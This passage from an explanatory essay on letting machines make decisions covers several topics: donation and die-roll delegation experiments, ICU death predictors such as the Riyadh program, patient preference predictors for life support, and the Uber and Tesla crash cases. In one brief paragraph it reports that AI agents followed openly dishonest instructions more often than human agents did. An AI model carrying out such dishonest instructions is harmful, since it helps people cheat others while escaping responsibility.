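| German and US samples, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| German and US samples, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Most people kept the decision, as Bigman and Gray's results suggest they would. But those who gave it up preferred to give it to a machine, more strongly so when the money was real. People also delegated more when they found the choice hard. In the German and US samples, 16.8% of those who found it very easy delegated, compared with 41.0% of those who found it very difficult.

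One explanation is that they thought the AI would choose better. Among the students who delegated to it, 44% gave that reason and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. For those who delegated to a human, the figures were 4% and 44%. But the researchers had told participants nothing about how good the AI was, and had trained it to imitate the choices of participants who decided for themselves.

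Hüholt and Szech suspect that people persuaded themselves to trust the AI. Participants with an AI delegate rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Participants with a human delegate rated AI's ability at 2.47 in both cases. The difference is small, and people may just think harder about a machine they could really use. But the ratings differed only in the group for whom a higher opinion of AI would make delegating easier to justify. People who delegated to the AI also reported feeling less responsible than people who delegated to a human.

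Escaping responsibility is more troubling when the person stands to gain. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people to report the result of a die roll and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. When people reported the roll themselves, nearly all told the truth. They cheated more when a machine reported for them, and the size of the increase depended on how they instructed the machine.

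Some people wrote explicit rules for the machine, such as which number to report after rolling a one. To cheat, they had to spell out the lie, and most stayed honest. Others set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, and most of them cheated. They could favour profit, knowing roughly what would happen, without ever telling the machine to lie. In related work on dilemmas where private and shared interests conflict, RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* reports that delegating appeared to change people's choices even though they fully controlled their agents' instructions.

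Köbis and colleagues also had people give openly dishonest instructions to human and AI agents, and the AI agents followed them more often. Managers who want something dishonest done have usually needed a willing employee, and some employees refuse.

People's acceptance of machine decisions was already a weak reason to let machines make more of them, and these experiments weaken it further. A person may accept a machine's decision because it spares them an unpleasant choice or lets them profit without feeling like a cheat. The people affected by the decision, such as the children who need the nets, have no reason to welcome either motive.

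### Reasons or habits

A company that designs an agent has to decide how often the agent should stop and ask the user. If people have good reasons to keep a decision, the company should respect that. But people who keep decisions out of habit will probably stop minding letting the agent decide after a few months, and constant requests only slow them down.

Much of the evidence fits the first reading. The students objected to the one action they couldn't check in time but were relaxed about advice they could ignore. The developers wanted to approve work they would have to answer for. Even paying for control need not be a mistake. Most of Owens and colleagues' participants followed a consistent rule about what control was worth to them, and people can reasonably pay for something they value, such as a cinema ticket, even if it earns them nothing. The developers who keep coding because they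 enjoy it are similar to Kuflik's crossword solvers.

Other results look more like habit. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises experiments on choosing lotteries in which people who had decided whether to delegate to an algorithm tended to stick to that choice in later rounds. A tiny adjustment can satisfy people's wish for control, so that wish doesn't seem to depend much on how much control they actually have. Aversion to AI has also shrunk over the years, and people who have used AI for a task want more of that task automated, although people who already liked AI may have been more likely to try it.

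Experience gives people evidence as well as habits, so the shrinking aversion doesn't settle the matter. A developer who stops approving each action after 500 sessions may have learned which actions are safe, or may have stopped looking. Anthropic's usage records would be the same in both cases. Her employer could find out by using Mitchell and colleagues' method of planting errors, with some in routine changes and some in risky ones. If she has learned where to look, she will catch the errors in the risky changes but miss those in the routine ones.

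## Should a machine decide when to end life support?

A hospital can't plant errors in decisions about ending life support to see whether anyone catches them. When doctors stop treatment and the patient dies, nobody learns what would have happened if treatment had continued.

Life support takes over for a failing organ or keeps the body going while it recovers. A ventilator breathes for the patient, dialysis does the work of the kidneys, drugs maintain blood pressure, and a tube supplies food and water. Doctors can withhold any of these treatments or withdraw them later. According to Relias Media's *Hippocrates in the ICU*, most patients who die in intensive care die after someone has decided to limit treatment.

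Decisions about life support often come one treatment at a time. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who has spent almost a week on a ventilator. Low blood pressure has damaged her brain, and her kidneys are close to failing. Her children must soon decide whether to add dialysis.

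### Who decides now

In many countries, patients who can decide for themselves can refuse any treatment, including life support. When patients can't decide, doctors look for an advance directive, a document they wrote earlier stating their wishes. Most people never write one, and a directive often doesn't cover the situation that arises, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*.

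The decision then usually passes to a surrogate, a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. Kerr and Gruben, in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers*, explain that the law generally ranks the candidates, who often include someone the patient appointed, a spouse, an adult child, a parent and a sibling. If none of them is able and willing, a court can appoint a stranger. The surrogate must follow the patient's known wishes or, if there are none, the patient's values and beliefs. If those are also unknown, the surrogate chooses whatever seems best for the patient.

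When an emergency leaves no time for this, doctors act in the patient's best interests, according to *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), an interview from the Technical University of Munich. Families and doctors who can't agree may end up in court. Countries differ in how much a surrogate's instructions bind doctors. In Singapore, doctors deciding about resuscitation don't have to follow a recorded plan or an appointed surrogate, as Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*.

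Whoever decides has to judge whether the patient will recover, and to what condition, and whether the patient would want to go on given that outlook. A program could answer either question without having any authority over the decision. It could estimate that the woman on the ventilator has a 10% chance of leaving hospital, or that she would probably refuse dialysis, and leave the decision to her children.

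Good answers to both questions still leave a judgment to make. Doctors call a treatment futile when they think it can't help. Relias Media's *Prediction of Medical Futility By Nurses vs Doctors* points out that futility combines a probability with a view of what the treatment is for. Three more days on a ventilator may matter a great deal to a patient whose son is flying home, even if they won't help the patient recover.

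### What a 95% risk of death means

Intensive care units have calculated patients' risks for decades. One well-known method is APACHE, short for Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation. Its second version, from 1985, scores 11 measurements, such as temperature, blood pressure and white blood cell count, by how far they are from normal. It adds points for coma, age and chronic disease. A formula combines the score with the reason for admission to estimate the patient's risk of death.

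Suppose 100 patients each have a 95% predicted risk of death. If the prediction is accurate, about 95 will die and five will go home, though by chance the number of survivors could easily be two or eight. Doctors can't tell from the score which five will survive, because all 100 patients have the same one. If doctors stop treatment for everyone, the five die too. Continuing it for everyone saves them but prolongs the dying of the other 95.

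Small errors in the estimated risk of death matter a lot when the risk is high. If doctors put the risk at 95% but it is really 90%, ten of every 100 patients could have survived, twice as many as the doctors believed.

No formula can establish whether five survivors in 100 justify treating all 100 patients. In *Prognosis-based Futility Guidelines*, Teno, Murphy and colleagues (1994) simulated a policy that would rule out life support only for patients with at most a 1% chance of surviving two months. Someone who dreads dying on machines might want to stop treatment even with a 10% chance of survival, while someone else might want to continue with a 1% chance. The patient's wishes therefore matter even when the prognosis is precise.

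### The Riyadh program

Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988), in *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis*, tried to identify the individual patients who would die despite treatment. They worked at a military hospital in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. They thought a single score from the day of admission was a poor basis for a decision about one person, so their Riyadh Intensive Care Program recalculated the score every day and followed the trend.

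The program multiplied the APACHE score by a factor that depended on how many organs had failed and for how long. It then applied a few cut-offs:

- If the score was above 35 on the first day, it predicted death.
- If the first score was between 31 and 35, it waited a day and predicted death unless the score had fallen by more than 2.5 points.
- On later days, it predicted death if the score jumped by more than 2.5 points in a day to above 27, or crept up past 35.

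Suppose a patient's APACHE score rises from 26 to 28 overnight and two organs fail. The correction factor for the first day with two failed organs is 1.052, which brings the score to about 29.5. Because the score has risen 3.5 points to a level above 27, the program predicts death. Without the organ failures, the score would have risen only two points and the program would have made no prediction.

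Chang and colleagues set the cut-offs using 100 patients and tested them on the next 210, without letting the predictions influence treatment. The program identified 37 of the 72 patients who died, and it made no false predictions of death.

The researchers estimated the long-term risk of a false prediction at no more than 1.4%. They used a rule of thumb that after *n* cases without an error, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, and they took *n* to be 210, the number of all patients in the test. But a family who have just heard that the program predicts their father's death need to know how often such predictions are wrong. The program made only 37 predictions of death, so the same rule gives an upper limit of about 8%.

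Later tests suggest that the higher figure was the better guide. Chang and Bihari (1994), in *Outcome Prediction for the Individual Patient in the ICU*, also found no false predictions in a larger validation. But the program did worse on records from a teaching hospital (Arnold, Clyburn and Willis, 1992, *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*) and at Guy's Hospital in London (Atkinson, 1994, *Identification of Futility in Intensive-Care*).

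| Test | Patients | Share of deaths it predicted | False predictions of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Riyadh | 210 | 51% | 0 of 37 |
| Chang and Bihari, larger validation | 831 | 38% | 0 of 109 |
| Arnold and colleagues, teaching hospital | 1,155 | 15% | 3 |
| Atkinson, Guy's Hospital | 3,600 | 23% | 6 of 137 |

Chang and colleagues had expected other hospitals to need different cut-offs, and recommended at least a year of testing in each unit.

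People also wrongly predict death. Chang and Bihari describe a comparison on 227 patients in which 11% to 17% of doctors' and nurses' predictions of death were wrong, and none of the program's were. The comparison slightly favors the program, which made no prediction for doubtful patients and so had fewer chances to be wrong. In the hospital that Arnold and colleagues studied, consultants had judged the outcome hopeless for 55% of the patients who died, while the program identified only 15%.

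### "Death by computer"

In August 1994, David Bihari, a consultant in intensive care at Guy's, told a BBC television programme that budget cuts would force him to use the program. He said it would help him and his staff identify patients whose treatment should stop. The computer displayed a coffin for any patient unlikely to survive 90 days.

The hospital rejected the plan the same night, according to The Independent's *'Death by computer' proposition dismissed*. A spokesman said that Bihari had no authority to use the program in clinical decisions and had not asked the ethics committee, and that the unit used it only to audit its own performance. Colleagues accused Bihari of scaremongering. The director of intensive care at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge said that his unit had had such a program for five years and that there was not much new about it.

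Bihari replied in a letter published in The Independent, *Computers do not decide to stop life support*. He wrote that doctors and families made these decisions and that the program was one source of information among several. He acknowledged that of the patients it predicted would die, one in 20 would leave hospital. But he said that perhaps one in four patients referred to intensive care could not get a bed, and he thought it unethical to ignore information that could help.

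Richard Nicholson, who edited the *Bulletin of Medical Ethics*, took a similar view: "The computer doesn't switch off the ventilator, the doctor does." The doctor does have the formal authority, but it is harder to tell who really decides when that doctor has to cut a £3.3 million budget and a coffin appears on the screen. Chang and Bihari calculated that stopping treatment on the day of each prediction at Guy's would have saved £745,213, enough to treat 500 straightforward heart-surgery patients. It would also have ended the lives of the six survivors, four of whom had a good quality of life, Atkinson reported. The program's predictions are no guide to whether the savings would justify those deaths.

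Another consultant at Guy's wrote in The Independent's *Computerised predictions of mortality* that if computers consistently outperformed doctors, people should not be afraid to entrust part of the decision to them, as they do in commercial aircraft. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but people usually notice when an autopilot fails. They may not notice when a program wrongly predicts that a patient will die, because if doctors act on the prediction, the patient's death makes it appear correct.

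### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A self-fulfilling prophecy of this kind can mislead a whole hospital. Suppose 100 patients have a certain brain injury, and 20 would survive if they all received full treatment. Their doctors think the injury is nearly always fatal and stop treatment for 75 of them, more or less at random. Of the other 25, five survive. The hospital records 95 deaths, and a program that learns from those records will estimate a 95% risk of death for the next such patient. As long as doctors keep stopping treatment at the same rate, the prediction will look accurate. Adding records from similar hospitals would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

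Doctors' own predictions have the same effect. *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* reports that doctors withdrew ventilators, blood pressure drugs and dialysis more often when they put a patient's chance of surviving intensive care below 10%. These estimates had a greater effect on patients who were less severely ill, and on those who had not asked for limits on life support. The doctors may have noticed something that the severity measures missed, so this doesn't prove them wrong, but a mistaken prediction would do the most harm to these patients.

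In a 2024 analysis from TRACK-TBI, an American study of traumatic brain injury, researchers matched patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early with similar patients whose treatment had continued. Many of those who stayed on treatment died anyway, but a substantial share later regained at least some independence. The comparison suggests that some of the patients who died after withdrawal would have recovered, but it can't establish how many, because matching can't account for everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

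Chang and colleagues knew about this problem, and replied that decisions based on clinical judgment are just as self-fulfilling and vary from one doctor to another. During their test, they kept the program's predictions out of treatment decisions, so those predictions could not be self-fulfilling, though the doctors' own predictions still could. In one exception, the team used the program to justify continuing full treatment for a patient whose doctors had judged the case hopeless, and the patient survived.

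Newer AI systems can use scans, doctors' notes and far more than 11 measurements, but they also learn from patients whose treatment somebody stopped. One safer use is identifying seriously ill people who might benefit from palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress. The National Academies' *Webinar Series* (2026) lists this among the ways AI is entering their care. A false prediction may lead to an unnecessary conversation, but the patient's other treatment can continue.

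### When doctors had the numbers

SUPPORT, a large American trial, reported in 1995 that doctors may not act on computed predictions, although these worries assume that they do. The trial covered patients in five teaching hospitals who were seriously ill with conditions such as coma, advanced cancer and the failure of several organs. Of those who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care, and 46% had been on a ventilator in their last three days.

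The SUPPORT researchers gave one group of doctors computed estimates of their patients' chances of survival, along with information about what the patients wanted. Specially trained nurses also talked to patients and families and encouraged discussion. Compared with usual care, these measures made no clear difference to when doctors wrote orders against resuscitation, how well they knew their patients' wishes, or how long patients spent in intensive care before they died.

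The result makes advice look less like an obviously safe compromise. Physicians in other experiments followed a machine's advice even when it was wrong, but the SUPPORT doctors carried on much as before. The two findings are compatible because a radiologist can respond to a mark on a mammogram with a small change to what they're already doing, while a doctor who acts on a bleak prognosis has to start a painful conversation. A hospital can't assume that people will give advice the weight it deserves, and has to measure what they do with it.

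### Guessing what the patient would want

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the second question, about the patient's wishes, into a factual question and a moral claim. The factual question is what this patient would choose now, if able to choose. The moral claim is that people should act on the answer. A program could help only with the factual question.

Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients want. Scientific American describes a review that compared surrogates' guesses with patients' wishes in nearly 20,000 decisions. The surrogates were right about two thirds of the time, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. One reason may be that they rely partly on their own preferences. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' own values, and their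 assumptions about life with dementia, seem to influence what they recommend for patients who have it.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted large surveys of which treatments people would accept in various situations, along with characteristics such as age, education and religion. A model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. If 80% of people like the patient would refuse a feeding tube, the model would give an 80% chance that the patient would too.

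A model that learned from past orders against resuscitation and used ethnicity could make different predictions for two patients with the same illness and the same values. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have such an order, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to historical mistrust. The model might also count a family's fear of neglect as a wish for more treatment.

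Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, a large language model trained further on material by or about one person, such as emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and recorded conversations with doctors. It would predict which treatments the person would want, how certain the person would be, and how much say the family should have.

Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after her heart stopped. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population model might predict that most young women in her position would refuse it, while her own writing might suggest that she would accept it.

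In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that the personalised predictor is unnecessary if the patient wrote something relevant, because her family can read it themselves, in context. If she didn't, Marchegiani argues, the model can only produce a plausible answer based on what other people tend to want.

S may fall between these cases, having left 40,000 messages with a few dozen faint clues among them that no relative could find in time. The best tool for finding them would be a search program that returned her original words. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, imagine a model that justifies its prediction by citing an old email in which a man said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. The email would be good evidence, but a language model's statement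 that such an email exists would be much weaker evidence until someone had found it.

### What the first tests show

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first predictor of this kind built with machine learning. Two of the researchers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier argued that expecting language models to overcome their limitations soon was too optimistic. The team used simpler methods and survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to try to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped.

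Researchers tested three models. One used only demographic facts, one used data that a hospital would probably have, and one added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, reaching up to 70.6%.

That is only slightly above the two thirds typical of surrogates in general. It also needs to be compared with a baseline. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a program that always answers "yes" will be right 65% of the time without using any information about the patient. The survey also asked people about an imagined emergency, which is quite different from deciding whether to switch off a ventilator after three weeks.

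Sim and colleagues studied something closer to a digital surrogate. In workshops, 15 people aged 40 or over each trained an AI agent on their own preferences and then tested it on five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life when relatives disagree. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreed with the participants on 86.7% of decisions about resuscitation, or all but about ten of 75. The participants had only just described their preferences to the agent, so the result doesn't show how well it would represent them ten years later.

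Participants disagreed about what the agent should be for. Some wanted it to help them think through their wishes, or to teach them about the choices ahead. Others imagined it defending their wishes against relatives, or acting as their surrogate with a human approving its decisions. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own predictor.

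### Better guesses and other things that matter

Predictors could be useful even without large gains in accuracy. Surrogates often find these decisions agonising, and a prediction could relieve them of the feeling that everything rests on their guess. A program can also help people who have nobody to decide for them. Six of the 15 participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops could not name a person they would trust with the decision.

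Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. A simple statistical model gives the same answer to the same facts, regardless of which relative is present. But critics of the personalised predictor have pointed out that a language model's answer can change with the wording or even the politeness of the question. Earp and colleagues accept this but reply that people's answers also depend on how a question is put, and that only testing can show which is worse.

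Some objections would remain even if the predictions were excellent. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that patients deserve a decision from someone who understands what is at stake in their particular life and takes responsibility for the outcome. A doctor who only passes on a program's answer fails to give them this, even if the answer is correct. Susienka thinks this failure degrades the dignity of both the patient, who is denied recognition as a person, and the doctor, who gives up a part of moral life.

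This is a strong reason against letting a program make the final decision, and a weaker one against taking its advice. A daughter who reads a prediction, questions it and then decides has taken responsibility. Susienka doubts that people will often reject the machine's advice, and the evidence on complacency supports her. But her argument applies poorly to a patient who said years earlier that she wanted a program to decide so that her children wouldn't have to. Refusing her request for the sake of her dignity would mean ignoring one of the few decisions she was able to make for herself.

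In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) focuses on who can be blamed. She distinguishes original decisions, which require independent thinking, from derivative decisions, which apply choices someone has already made. A sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones on the field. In her view, computers should make only derivative decisions, so that responsibility leads back to a person willing to accept it.

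The distinction between derivative and original decisions is useful for directives. If a patient has written "stop the ventilator if I have not responded to speech for 60 days", a machine that applied the instruction would be making a derivative decision. If the directive said only "no heroic measures", the machine would have to decide what counts as heroic, which would be an original decision. Alrawashdeh admits that it is often hard to tell the two kinds apart.

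People's wishes also change. A young man may say he would rather die than lose his legs, yet some people with devastating injuries, even paralysis, report a better quality of life a year later than before, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care unpredictably. Supporters reply that this is as much a problem for relatives and written directives.

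They are right, but the reply also implies that a better predictor would achieve less. Suppose that 30% of patients would now reverse an earlier choice, and that neither relatives nor programs can tell which ones. A program that correctly predicts 70.6% of the earlier choices would then correctly predict about 58% of the present ones. Relatives who correctly predict two thirds of the earlier choices would correctly predict about 57% of the present ones. The program's advantage would shrink from about four percentage points to less than two.

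The family may also have a claim to be involved that doesn't depend on accuracy. Dan Brock, who directed medical ethics at Harvard Medical School, told Scientific American that even if a predictor is better, it doesn't automatically follow that we should use it. Earp and colleagues answer that many people value their family's involvement because they assume the family knows what they want. They cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know. Those patients care about how the decision is made, and their preference can be respected only by letting their relatives decide instead of a predictor.

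For S, whose husband and parents disagree, a prediction would probably act as a tie-breaker. The family would still have formal authority, but the prediction would largely determine the decision. Some critics of the proposal argue that a predictor should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question their judgment or settle their disputes. That requirement seems sensible, and an accuracy of 70.6% doesn't meet it.

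### Advice, default or final decision

Besides advising or deciding, a machine could set what happens if nobody acts. The default could be to continue treatment or to stop it.

| Role | What the machine does | Who has to act before treatment stops | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Estimates survival or predicts the patient's wishes | A person | People ignore it or follow it too readily |
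| Default to continue | Keeps treatment going and calls for a review on set dates | A person | Unwanted treatment lasts too long |
| Default to stop | Ends treatment on a set date unless someone objects | Nobody | A patient without visitors has no one to object |
| Final decision | Ends treatment | Nobody | No one can correct a mistake |

A default to continue treatment is much easier to defend than a default to end it, provided that the reviews happen and somebody with authority attends them. If a machine wrongly continues treatment, the patient may suffer for days, but somebody can still stop the treatment, whereas wrongly ending it kills the patient. Engineers applied the same reasoning to the insulin pump that could only withhold insulin.

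A default to stop life support would be hardest on patients who are alone, the people predictors are supposed to help most. They have no attentive family to object to a bad prediction, so the decision would rest only on the prediction.

The present evidence supports using machines to advise on a patient's prognosis and likely wishes, with a person making any decision to stop life support. The prognoses would need to be tested on patients whose treatment continued, and the predicted wishes would need to come with the evidence behind them. This arrangement would leave some patients on life support longer than they would have wanted. Requiring a person to decide would be harder to justify if a predictor proved far more accurate than relatives and the patient had chosen it in advance.

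The best time to use a predictor may be well before a decision about life support is needed, while the person can still say if it guesses wrong. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that it could draft a directive for a healthy person to correct and approve. Applying that directive later is much closer to following an instruction. *PreCare* (2025) explores a related idea, an AI assistant that helps people work out their values and prepare for decisions about future care.

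Machines already make one kind of life-or-death decision without waiting for approval. An implanted defibrillator, placed under the skin with a wire to the heart, monitors the heart's rhythm. When it detects a rhythm that could kill within minutes, it delivers an electric shock, usually within seconds. Waiting for consent at that point would be useless because the patient may already be unconscious. The patient agreed to automatic shocks before the operation, and although an unnecessary shock is painful and sometimes dangerous, it is usually less harmful than a missed cardiac arrest.

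An implanted defibrillator cannot detect that its owner is dying of cancer and wants to be left in peace, so it may keep delivering shocks in the last hours of life. A doctor can turn off the shocks without surgery and without stopping the heart, but someone has to raise the subject in time.

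## Who answers for a machine's decision, and where has the law drawn lines?

If nobody turns off a dying patient's defibrillator, people can usually work out who should have done it. Engineers designed the device, a doctor set it up, and somebody in charge of the patient's care knew that death was near. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learned its behaviour from data, or when many people each controlled a small part of what went wrong.

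### The responsibility gap

Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn undermine this arrangement. He reasoned that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they can't control, and that they can't control a machine unless they can predict what it will do. Since neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict its behaviour, even in principle, he concluded that neither is responsible for it. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

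The argument works better for particular accidents than for the decision to release the machine. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but knows enough to be at fault. Likewise, a company that can't predict its machine's behaviour usually knows this. A gap in responsibility remains when the company tested the machine thoroughly and had good reasons to release it, but the machine still killed someone.

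The law can fill part of that gap by making somebody pay without proof of fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of legal liability require only causal control over an event. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Victims may therefore receive compensation even when nobody is guilty of the harm.

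AI agents make it harder to identify even someone who should pay for the harm. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that no single person controls every step behind an agent's action, and that agents act faster than people can intervene. But they object to explaining a failure by calling the agent autonomous. An agent that deletes a company's database can do so only because somebody gave it permission. Tracing who gave permission is a good way to find the people involved, though it doesn't settle how much each is to blame.

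### Six seconds in Tempe

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* and in its full report.

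| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle, then later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determined that a crash was imminent and left the response to Vasquez |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up |
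| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez began to steer |

The car was more than 100 metres away when it detected Herzberg. Uber had designed the software not to brake in an emergency if braking could soften a collision but not prevent it. The company had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could check afterwards whether operators had been paying attention, but the NTSB found it rarely did.

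The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors.

Prosecutors divided the blame much more sharply, charging Vasquez, the backup driver, but not Uber. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of another county, as Polk (2019) explained in a letter. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to Fortune (2019), which also reported that the company had settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez, who was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous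 Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology, even if the operator had little control over it.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that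 the headlines left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored a filter that kept clogging. She draws the idea from a few famous accidents, so her work doesn't show how often operators are blamed in this way.

Vasquez fits the description only partly. She had a clear job and was watching television instead, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the NTSB also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber could have predicted that someone alone in a car that mostly drove itself would stop watching the road, and it was much better placed than she was to do something about it. Her guilt seems real, but it doesn't adequately explain why no one else faced charges.

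### The verdict against Tesla

Blame extended beyond the driver in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

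McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the Tesla's cruise control and took the car well above its set speed of 45 mph, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida judge denies Tesla motion for summary judgement in wrongful death suit* (2025). He said the car gave him no warning. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom disagreed that he was automatically the only one at fault, "particularly given McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision" (Stempel, 2025).

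In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share nearly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) describes this as the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. It may have mattered that the victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, had never chosen to rely on Autopilot. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash, a jury cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

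Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the 11th Circuit. In July 2026, while the appeal was pending, Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the losses (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

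Business groups also support Tesla. The plaintiffs had said that the car lacked a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that none of these was standard in 2019, and that a car which brakes for objects beside the road may also brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. It warns that companies will add fewer safety features if they have to pay because they added one without adding several more.

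That worry is fair for safety features in general, but weaker for a feature that encourages drivers to pay less attention, because such a feature creates part of the danger that the missing safety features would have reduced. If a warning light fails, drivers are about as safe as they were without it. McGee, by contrast, said he had counted on Autopilot to stop.

### Tracking and tracing

Both of these cars had a person at the wheel who did not control what mattered. Diplomats and campaigners who discuss autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control" for what is missing in such cases, but for years nobody had said exactly what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions.

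The first condition, tracking, requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It also requires that the machine would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. For example, one program seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from huskies without error, but it was actually detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it wasn't tracking what people cared about.

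The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the machine be in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may justly hold them to account for its effects.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. It followed Herzberg's position until it hit her, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going, so her presence did not make it slow down. Whether the car met the tracing condition depends on how strictly that condition is read. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, which creates a responsibility gap. Uber came close to this because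 its engineers relied on the operator, who relied on the car.

Uber's managers, though, were surely in a *position* to understand both things. If that is enough, a company can satisfy the tracing condition even if nobody does anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that tracing needs people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, and Uber did badly by that stricter standard.

In Key Largo the car responded to McGee's foot on the accelerator, but not to the reasons for braking that he would have had if he had looked up. It isn't obvious which a car should follow, because drivers sometimes have a good reason to accelerate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would give traffic rules priority over a driver's interpretation of them, whereas the European rules on speed assistance let the driver override the system by pressing the accelerator.

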